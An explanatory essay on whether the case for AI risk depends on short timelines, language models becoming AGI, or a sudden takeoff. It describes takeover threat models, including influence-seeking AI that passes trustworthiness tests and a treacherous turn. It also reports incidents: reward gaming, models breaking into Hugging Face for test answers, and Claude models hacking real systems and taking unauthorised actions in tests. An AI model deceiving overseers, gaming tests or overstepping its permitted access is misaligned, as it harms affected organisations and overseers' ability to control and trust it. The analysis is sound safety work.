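Casper is right that safety work won't be over when AGI arrives. Even a successful pause would need inspectors for as long as it lasted. But timelines still affect when the work has to start. The institutions Casper wants take years to build, so a government needs some idea of how soon it will depend on them.

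### What a wrong date costs

People who act on a short timeline that proves wrong may lose the public's trust. Ord points out that forecasters who name a year may mean it as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard about the AI Futures Project's scenario and media outlets reported it as a firm prediction. If AGI then arrived in 2035, those who had warned about it might have lost much of their influence just when they needed it.

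They may also have neglected foundational work. After Ord published *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't enough time to write another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. Policies designed for short timelines can also go wrong if AGI takes longer. Limits on chip exports to China may hold back its AI companies for a few years, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035, it would have had 13 years to catch up. According to Ord, the White House considered this risk when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

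Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. This weakens the case for treating a later date as the cautious guess, though it doesn't prove that forecasters still underestimate progress, because many have since moved to earlier dates.

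If people plan for 2045 and AGI arrives in 2028, the students they hoped to recruit will still be at university and the treaty they planned will still be a draft. Governments will have only the bluntest measures left, and may have to choose them within weeks. Lifland and colleagues add that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, it probably won't be able to stop China from stealing the training method.

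Lost trust can be rebuilt and neglected research resumed if there is time, but there may be no second chance after a takeover. This is a good reason to prepare for early dates somewhat more than their probability alone would suggest. The argument is stronger for institutions that have barely started preparing than for people who already spend most of their effort on the next few years. Ord advises governments, civil society and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but warns that the specialists may already be betting on one.

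## Does the case require that large language models become AGI?

Most people who expect AGI within a few years expect it to come from large language models or something close to them. Many critics think language models cannot become AGI, and some conclude from this that AGI is far off and that people can therefore ignore the risk.

The writer Sarah Constantin makes only part of this argument in the essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. The essay denies only that bigger language models will bring this about soon. That is a disagreement about when and how AGI will arrive, and it doesn't make AGI any less dangerous.

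The step from language models to dates is also weaker than it looks. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that language models can become AGI and, if they can, a 60% chance that they will do so within ten years. If they can't, you give other methods a 20% chance of succeeding in that time. The chance of AGI within ten years is then

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%.

If a critic convinces you that language models will never become AGI, the figure falls to 20%. That is a large drop, but you can't use the failings of language models to judge whether 20% is too high.

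### What the doubters expect instead

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that language models will become AGI but doesn't think this undermines the case for AI safety. In an April 2023 essay, he sorted the algorithms that might produce transformative AI into six categories. The first two are language models, and the third covers systems that resemble or include them. The other three are quite different, and the one he thinks most likely is a learning algorithm that doesn't use deep neural networks. He called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks the first two categories, and usually the third, will stop improving before they can transform the world.

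This June, he withdrew the word "plateau", pointing out that the chess program Stockfish keeps getting much better but isn't going to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that transformative AI needs. This claim is more careful but harder to test, because he can count any new achievement among the things language models were always going to be good at. He also keeps most of his reasons to himself, in case they are correct and would help someone build AGI sooner.

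He has published some of them in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which argues that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge, but it is unclear how they could go much further. People can do without that kind of imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua with no grammatical language around them created one, whereas a model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences. Byrnes also points out that the cortex uses roughly the same circuit, repeated many times, for vision, language and scientific invention. He takes this as evidence that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm exists, and that somebody will eventually find it.

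Other prominent doubters expect different routes to AGI. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, but not language models. Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning ideas with something else. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious before moving to DeepMind, works on the overlap between AI and neuroscience. All three are more confident than Byrnes that language models will fall short of AGI, but none of these routes is a reason to think AGI is impossible.

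People who say that "language models" can't become AGI may also mean different things. Some mean that scaling up today's design won't produce AGI. Others mean that no system trained to predict text will become AGI, whatever its design. Companies already supplement text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Byrnes counts models with this extra training as language models, so he is claiming more than that text prediction alone is not enough.

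### What the models have done since

In October 2025, one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The sceptic thought mathematicians were using language models only as a search tool, but agreed that new proofs would count as novel ideas if a model could read the literature and produce them when asked.

That view of mathematics now looks wrong. AI has since improved at mathematics so quickly that Patel expects superintelligence years earlier than he did. Learning from human text therefore need not limit how capable models become, at least where a program can check the answer. The sceptic of October 2025 also doubted that models would improve rapidly at "agentic" tasks, in which they take many actions to reach a goal. That prediction looks wrong too, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown.

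Evidence from messier work gives the doubters more support. METR's staff did not find the AI tests that models designed useful, and Naam found that real work inside OpenAI and Google lagged far behind METR's trend.

These results are compatible. A model can practise on a huge number of proofs because a program can reject the bad ones, but no program can reliably check whether a research question was worth asking. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if language models will always lack some abilities, as Byrnes believes, but it would look much the same if they were still improving at everything and had further to go on some tasks.

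Other sceptical predictions remain untested. Nobody yet knows whether language models will meet Byrnes's standard for AGI, which is an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will always be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini recommended wide margins of error, because language models might keep improving or might run into something that stops them. That still seems right, although an early stop now seems less likely.

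### How long would a replacement take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that if the doubters are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, the wait depends on how big an advance is required. The last advance as big as the transformer came nine years ago, in 2017, and the last as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, came sixteen years ago.

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The rule follows from assuming that today is a random point in the gap between the last advance and the next. The next one comes within t years only if the T years already gone make up more than T/(t + T) of the whole gap. For a random point, the chance of that is

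P(next within t years) = 1 − T/(t + T) = t/(t + T).

| Next advance within | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

There is thus a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one like deep learning within a little over five. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to become AGI predict similar dates.

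The formula bases each column on a single past gap, and Alexander's own list of landmarks shows how far off it can be. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, the rule would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. That landmark came in 2010. This doesn't refute the rule, which allowed a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, but anyone who had planned for 1985 would have been 25 years early.

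The answer also depends on which past advance is used for comparison. If it is the 2024 method of having models reason step by step before answering, there is a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months. If it is the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, reaching a 25% chance takes more than twenty years. Alexander uses the transformer because LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with language models and transformers. But the transformer's importance became clear only later, so a paper describing its replacement may already exist, in which case the next advance is closer than the formula implies.

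The next paradigm might also not be enough for AGI. Suppose there is a one in three chance that it is, and that it takes two years to develop after it appears. To produce AGI within ten years, it must appear within eight. The chance of that is 47% with T = 9 and 33% with T = 16, so the chance of AGI by this route is about 16% or 11%. Those figures are much lower than those in the table, but far above the 1% that Chappell's argument requires.

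The formula also doesn't justify being sure that AGI is near. Whatever the value of T, it gives a 25% chance of waiting longer than 3T, which means past 2053 for an advance like the transformer and past 2074 for one like deep learning.

fergusq, the commenter who objected to Chappell's argument, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. If AI has had only one major new architecture in a decade, fergusq argues, a groundbreaking one for AGI is improbable. But one per decade is not a low rate. If such advances come at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/9), or 67%. fergusq is on firmer ground in saying that many steps may remain. If AGI needs three more advances of this size, the chance of getting all of them within ten years is only 10%.

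Even after someone finds the right idea, developing it may take a long time. The sceptic of October 2025 thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from an idea to working AGI in seven years. Byrnes replied that in 2018 there were only a paper or two on language models of this kind, and that seven years later there were about 40,000 and the models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sceptic answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, and it shows that seven years may be too short, but ruling out AGI in the next seven years requires showing that they will almost certainly be too short.

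A new paradigm would also start with advantages that language models lacked. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers. He expects them to keep using language models for as long as bigger ones give better results, then try existing alternatives and continue from where the language models stopped. The last part is optimistic, because a brain-like system that learned from scratch might begin far behind the language models it replaced. Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm will take 5 to 25 years, but stresses that nobody knows.

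### Would another route be safer?

Even if AGI is far off, that alone doesn't justify ignoring the risk, because early work can still be worth doing. When a reader objected that nobody could guarantee AI wouldn't stall for thirty years, Byrnes agreed but said that preparing shouldn't require such a guarantee. He argued that refusing to prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance it won't arrive is much worse than Pascal's wager, and compared it to leaving a heater beside the curtains because the house might not burn down. Bengio also objects to arguments for not worrying, because he considers the basic case for concern strong.

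Ignoring AGI from a different paradigm would require evidence that it is very unlikely to arrive or that it would probably be safe. Byrnes thinks it would be more dangerous than a language model. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that when a language model does something competent, it is mostly because a person would have written something similar in that situation. As a rough example, he says a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a hard mathematical proof before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict human text, and 30% after all its later training. So nearly all the improvement comes from imitation, which also brings human habits such as being helpful and following norms.

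A brain-like AI would learn about people without copying them. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to queue only if you already want some. In the same way, an AI could learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind. Its reward function, the code that scores how well it is doing, would determine what it wanted, and nobody knows how to write code that rewards real concern for others. Simple systems already exploit badly written rewards. One program meant to play Tetris paused the game forever so that it never lost.

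LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about his own approach. *summaries of top forum posts 24th 30th april 2023* (2023) describes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which LeCun proposed making AI easier to steer by having it optimise set objectives as it runs, and denied that matching those objectives to human values is particularly hard. If he is right, moving away from language models could reduce the danger. But that dispute is about how hard it is to write a good objective, and pointing out the limits of language models doesn't settle it.

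One of Byrnes's readers wondered whether an unknown algorithm might be easy to control. Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning, not with an unknown algorithm, so his pessimism applies only to some of the alternatives. Another reader argued that developers would probably combine a new method with language models, or with far more imitation than the brain uses, because that would give useful results sooner. Such a mixture might keep some of the human habits that Byrnes expects the new method to lose.

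His claim that the alternatives are worse is therefore quite speculative. The case for AI safety requires only that the alternatives are not reliably safe, and the lack of any accepted way to write a safe reward function is good evidence for that.

The difference between the routes may also be shrinking. Byrnes warned that the more companies train language models to succeed at tasks by any means, the less protection imitation gives. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers behaved much as one would expect from that warning. A language model also doesn't have to become AGI to be dangerous, since the systems in Carlsmith's argument need not be AGI. Byrnes thinks language models probably won't be able to overthrow humanity, but he isn't sure enough to discourage people from preparing for it.

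### Does research on today's models carry over?

The route to AGI matters a great deal to people choosing what to research. Techniques for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, or for reading a model's written reasoning, may be useless for an AI that doesn't learn from text or reason in words. Byrnes says most research on aligning language models doesn't apply to the systems he studies.

Safety tests might not carry over either. If a company tests a finished language model and finds that it can't help someone build a weapon, the result stays informative for a while because the model's training has stopped. A brain-like AI would keep learning after the test and might later become able to help, so testers would have to measure how it learns as well as what it can do.

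Some lessons don't depend on imitating text. The agent that ran to the coin's old position learned through reinforcement, as Byrnes expects a future AGI to. Exploitable rewards are a problem for any method that uses rewards. Another researcher agreed with much of a similar argument but thought it was an overstatement to say that language models provide almost no evidence about aligning future AI. Securing computers against theft, investigating accidents and training officials would also be useful whichever method produces AGI.

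The field could divide its effort among several routes to AGI. In 2025, Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance assumed that language models would lead smoothly to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI will come by a quite different route, and that 5% of the effort goes into preparing for it. Per percentage point of probability, the language-model route then gets about eight times as much effort as the other route. Anyone who accepts that 30% chance should be able to explain why the gap is so large. Language models are probably more urgent and easier to study, which could justify it.

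Safety work on routes to AGI other than large language models is harder because nobody can experiment on an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes's answer is to study the brain, including how innate drives lead people to care about each other. If AGI doesn't resemble the brain, much of that work could be wasted too.

### Why a pause could backfire

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes would like AGI to come later, but he thought such a pause would help only if AGI came from language models, or perhaps from something related to them. If AGI needs a new algorithm, a ban on very large training runs wouldn't make that algorithm harder to find. It might even speed up the search, because companies that couldn't train larger models would compete on new ideas instead, and more researchers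 could afford to work at the frontier. If nothing dangerous then came of language models, people might also remember the pause as an overreaction and reject the next one.

He acknowledged that, on the other side, a pause would mean weaker coding assistants and less profit to reinvest in research, and would give governments practice for later. On balance, he expected a pause to speed up progress on algorithms, but without much confidence. That judgement looks weaker now, because a pause would take away a much more useful assistant than the ordinary programming tools he had compared AI assistants to. In November, METR assessed Anthropic and found that the company's progress had sped up a great deal, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

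A supporter of a pause doesn't have to be sure about the route. Suppose a pause would delay AGI by three years if it comes from language models, and bring it forward by one year if it comes from something else. If p is the probability that it comes from language models, the average delay is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 years.

This is positive whenever p is above 25%. With these invented figures, someone who thinks language models will probably fail could still support the pause, but someone as doubtful as LeCun or Marcus should oppose it.

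If Byrnes is correct, Christiano's proposal to pause progress on algorithms has the right target but would be far harder to enforce. Byrnes worries about researchers trying out small models and publishing the results, and he considers regulating this work close to hopeless. He instead asks researchers to keep their most relevant ideas private, as engineers at SpaceX do, though he admits this wouldn't gain much time.

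Watching large data centres might not help much either. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could learn from scratch with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, on something like a single gaming chip. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train one. His guess depends on his view of what the brain computes. But a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the first version of a new method would be inefficient, so somebody would build a powerful system on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could build one on a gaming chip. In that case, inspectors at the big data centres would still have a chance to notice it first.

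Campaigns that target language models in particular face a related problem, because researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful can say that they don't like language models either. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is doing this work already describes it in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness".

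## Does the case require a sudden takeoff or a hostile superintelligence?

In the best-known story of an AI catastrophe, a machine improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it, and then turns its power against people. Advocates of AI safety have since made versions of the case that drop the claim about speed, the claim about the machine's goals, or both, so finding this story far-fetched is not enough reason to dismiss the whole risk.

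### How the argument changed

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind a fast takeoff in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a successor that was better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

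Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into a rough formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. If the AI does the research itself, the effort may grow in proportion to its intelligence. In that case, intelligence grows exponentially if the AI stays equally hard to improve. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Good gave a reason to expect the effort to grow, but he didn't give one to expect the difficulty to stay low.

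Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, questioned whether one system would suddenly become far more capable than every other. He also thought the standard example misdescribes how people build AI. In it, the owner of a paperclip factory receives a finished superintelligence, types in the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and loses control of it. Today's developers work in roughly the reverse order, first setting a goal or a source of feedback, which the system then learns from to become capable. The example also depends on human preferences being too subtle for a machine to learn, yet machines already learn skills that nobody can spell out, such as recognising faces.

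The point about preferences doesn't settle much, because an AI can learn what people want without wanting it too. The doubt about speed was more damaging. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three steps for which Bostrom's argument needed a sudden jump:

- One AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else, only if it is far ahead of all other AIs.
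- People can't solve alignment by trial and error if the first serious error is also the last.
- A misaligned AI is more likely to get away with behaving well until it is strong enough to win (Bostrom's "treacherous turn") if no weaker AI has already tried to deceive people and failed.

Even so, someone can doubt that a jump will happen and still worry about it. A reader of Adamczewski's work had the impression that many people moved by this argument think a jump is less than 50% likely. If a jump has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, the risk from jumps alone is 5%, as high as Carlsmith's original total.

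Like Ngo, Garfinkel was wary of "justification drift", his term for a community's reasons changing while its conclusion stays the same. The reasons did change, but people also replace an argument when they find a better one, and we can tell which happened here only by examining the new arguments. Garfinkel favoured more work on AI safety, partly because he thought fewer than a hundred people were doing it with the very long term in mind. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still supported expanding the field but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers people had committed because of them.

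### A catastrophe without a jump

A single AI can defeat all the others only if it is far ahead of them. But as Adamczewski points out, people could lose control of the future even if thousands of AIs were equally capable, as long as all of them were far more capable than people.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen. The first doesn't require any AI to seek power, and starts from the difference between what people can measure and what they care about. A police force can try many ways of reducing reported crime and keep whichever work, but it is much harder to test whether people are actually safer. AI will make this trial and error far more powerful. An automated police force might therefore reduce complaints by hiding its failures and suppressing the people who complain, and companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators.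 People would notice and correct such problems for a while, but eventually the system would be too complicated for anyone to follow, and they would need AI to make the corrections too.

In Christiano's other story, some AIs do want influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would score well, because a good score is a way to get it. Testing AIs for trustworthiness could favour the ones that are best at seeming trustworthy. These AIs might do useful work for years, until so much depended on them that people couldn't recover if they all failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the failure. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs.

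One objection to both stories is that people could fix misaligned AIs while the AIs are still weak. A researcher who summarised Adamczewski's work replied that a fault can be easy to see but hard to fix, and that a slightly misaligned AI may be too useful to give up. The researcher still expected humanity to cope, but mostly out of general faith in its ability to deal with problems. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take drastic action.

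The objection is still strong, because gradual change gives people many chances to correct mistakes, and the pessimist has to explain why they would miss all of them. Another reader of Adamczewski's work felt confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less confident about faster ones.

People would also have to act before they depended completely on the AIs. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

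### What speed adds

A fast takeoff gives people less time to correct errors, and it gives whoever is first a larger lead. One formula can illustrate both. Suppose the ability of the best AI doubles every *d* months, and the second-best developer is always six months behind. The leader's AI is then

2^(6/d)

times as capable as its nearest rival. If people take six months to find and fix a fault, the same formula gives how much more capable AI becomes in the meantime.

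| Ability doubles every | Advantage of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A real AI system's ability varies from task to task, and rivals might catch up by copying the leader's methods. But in a fast takeoff, a lead that would hardly matter in a slow one could be decisive, and a safety test from six months earlier would be almost useless.

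A faster takeoff makes the danger worse but isn't its source. Christiano thinks that in a fast enough takeoff, much the same problems would occur inside one company instead of across the whole economy. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he lists many factors that raise the risk and says that some risk would remain after removing almost any one of them.

### Two models of a fast takeoff

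Byrnes expects a very sudden takeoff, and he doesn't think AI has to improve itself to cause one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once the new, brain-like kind of AI he expects does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. That would take two years at most, and a single training run might do it within a week. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that ordinary effort would be enough to cause a sudden takeoff.

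The AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. According to Byrnes, its *AI 2027* scenario has millions of person-years of research going into roughly the same gap. The research is hard and keeps getting harder, but AI takes it over and the effort rises even faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up while remaining continuous.

A team of 15 people could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in two years. The other model requires a million person-years, which would take a company with 1,000 researchers a thousand years, so AI has to do almost all the work. If 100,000 copies of an AI each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would finish in one year.

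The two models imply very different amounts of warning. If AI Futures Project is right, outsiders with access to the leading companies could watch research speed up before superintelligence arrived. If Byrnes is right, the dangerous kind of AI will look unimpressive until shortly before the end, and its developers will probably never sell it. People would have to work out how to align and test it while it still seemed irrelevant. They couldn't leave much of this work to the new AIs, because by the time those AIs could help with alignment, inventing superintelligence would be easier for them. Byrnes thinks a deliberate effort to slow down would gain months at best.

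Byrnes mainly argues that progress would be gradual only if something held it back, and he can't see what would let an AI become impressive but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. But nobody has invented this technology yet, so his failure to see an obstacle is weak evidence that there isn't one. One of his readers suspected that the brain's algorithm has many more working parts than he assumes, in which case developers would probably find them one at a time. Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. He gives examples of simple ideas that took people a long time to find, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His scenario deserves some probability, but he has not shown that it should be anyone's central forecast.

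### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR's team examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Their estimate of the speed-up is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

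The finding is also narrower than some reports suggest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but nobody knows whether the speed-up extends to messier work. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

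A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. What happens next depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of research each time it improves by a certain step, and that the next step takes six months. If every step requires the same amount of work, the one after takes three months, then six weeks, and so on. However many steps there are, they take no longer than

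6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

If each step requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and the total time approaches 6 / (1 − 0.75), or 24 months. If each step requires twice as much work, every step takes six months and progress doesn't accelerate. If the work more than doubles, progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report similarly and stresses that it found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. That is worrying, but an assessment covering a year or so of faster progress can't show how hard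 the later steps will be.

So far, the evidence fits the AI Futures Project's model better than Byrnes's. He expects language models to remain an ordinary research tool, like Google or a programming library, but a tool that accounts for most of a doubling already looks like more than that. His prediction about a new kind of AI could still be true.

AI can progress quickly while posing little present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. Evidence of fast progress shows that there may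 be little time to correct misaligned AI, but it doesn't show whether AI will be misaligned.

### Losing control to obedient machines

Some versions of the argument don't require an AI that disobeys anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a detailed one, arguing that governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that raised its money from AI companies and relied on machines for its defence could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now. Most people could end up with no say in what happened even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

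The strongest objection is that people with obedient AIs could use them to prevent this. An AI that really served its owner would explain what was happening and help people to organise while their votes still counted. Supporters of the argument reply that those who hold back would lose out to competitors. Christiano likewise expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. That reply is convincing for one country acting alone, but much less so if the major powers agree on limits. The argument therefore requires that international cooperation fail for a long time and that people's votes and property stop protecting them.

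The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, where one event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, where AI adds to many smaller problems at once. These include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive each of them alone, but together they weaken it until it collapses after a shock it would once have recovered from, such as a long power cut.

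But societies also repair damage, and they try harder when the damage is obvious. Suppose AI does four units of damage a year and people repair a fifth of the outstanding damage each year. The total stops growing at 20 units, because a fifth of 20 is four. If society would collapse at 30 units, accumulation alone would cause a collapse only if AI did more than six units of damage a year. A collapse needn't be permanent, either. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and prosperous a generation later. Kasirzadeh's mechanism is a plausible way for AI to do serious harm, but for the harm to be existential, damage must outpace repair nearly everywhere and recovery must fail.

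### Dangerous knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate about rogue AI has distracted people from a more basic danger. In a 2025 essay, he argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it stayed under human control, because of the power it would give its users. There may be what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but an AI that greatly sped up science might find one, and the understanding used to develop new medicines can also be used to develop new weapons.

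People might use AI to carry out mass killings. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted the apocalypse and then tried to bring it about with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and failed to kill more mainly because they botched the attacks. An AI could have supplied the competence they lacked. Companies can train their models to refuse to help with such weapons, but others can build models that don't refuse, or cheaply remove the safeguards from models they can download.

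Nielsen concludes that much alignment research may do harm, because it makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous abilities sooner, while doing little to help society withstand them. He would put more effort into the institutions, laws and norms that protect people from dangerous technology.

The best reply is that superintelligence would help defenders too. It could design vaccines and watch for outbreaks, and governments could control the equipment attackers need. One reader also suggested aligning AI to a principle of not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually handled new dangers as they appeared, but doubts they can if dangers appear much faster, so his argument still depends partly on speed. It also depends on whether any recipe for ruin works without rare materials, which nobody knows. If none does, even a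 very capable AI can't give a small cult one it could use.

### AI that is worse than people

All the arguments so far assume AI that is very capable, at least in large numbers, but the scenario *Slopworld 2035* assumes AI that is less capable than people. It begins with a fictional company, Vastum, firing 99% of the architects at a firm it has bought and replacing them with a chatbot. The resulting buildings are mouldy, hot and badly planned, but they are so cheap that developers still make a profit, and the residents can't find anywhere else to live.

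The same thing happens to other professions. AI companies have too much money at stake to admit that their products are inferior, so they attack the experts who criticise them. As people rely on chatbots to think for them, fewer can spot the mistakes. Finally, a chatbot assures officials that it is safe to connect an AI to the nuclear warning system. They do so, and the AI mistakes a cloud of balloons for incoming missiles.

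The author says that this story probably won't happen, but that it is in some ways more plausible than the usual ones because it doesn't require AI to outwit humanity. Its weakness is that people usually notice when things stop working. Planes that crash and buildings that grow mould lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and a company that kept its experts could advertise that. The scenario requires almost all of these corrections to fail. It also requires somebody to give an unreliable machine authority over nuclear weapons. Governments could forbid that without resolving anything else about AI.

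AI's progress has also made part of the story look dated. Vastum's chatbots never become good enough to replace experts, whereas real models now solve mathematical problems that experts couldn't, which makes a world of uniformly mediocre AI less likely. But people might be more likely to overtrust an AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, because its successes would give them a reason to rely on it where it is weak.

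### What the incidents of 2026 show

The case for taking some precautions doesn't require AGI, because models that fall short of most definitions of it have already caused harm that nobody intended. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into an outside company during a test, Anthropic searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access to the real internet.

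*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a live database and another published harmful software that ended up on 15 real systems. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these events to both a faulty setup and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The developers wanted neither, so the events are real evidence of misalignment. But it would be easy to read too much into them. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and the testers had asked them to hack something. A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation would have been doing its job.

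These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The model that broke into a database did so to finish a test, and nothing in these cases suggests a long-term plan to gain power. The damage was limited, and the incidents were rare even in tests of this kind. Anthropic's first search found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts where it thought the model could have reached the internet. It later scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. We can't infer from these rates how often models would do harm in ordinary use, where they have safeguards but also far more opportunities.

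The incidents undermine the idea that only a hostile superintelligence could act against people's wishes. They also show that developers can overlook such behaviour, since one of Anthropic's cases dated from January and came to light only in August. But a permanent loss of control would also require much more capable AI, much greater dependence on it, or people who use it to do enormous damage.

### What each version assumes instead

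No version of the argument gets rid of a premise for free.

| Version | Premise it drops | Premise it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff from a new method | AI that improves itself | Someone will discover a simple and very powerful way of learning |
| Continuous but fast takeoff | A sudden breakthrough | AI's research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research |
| Pursuit of measurable goals | A sudden jump and AI that wants power | People go on delegating after they can no longer check the results |
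| Influence-seeking AI | A sudden jump | Training produces such AI and tests fail to catch it |
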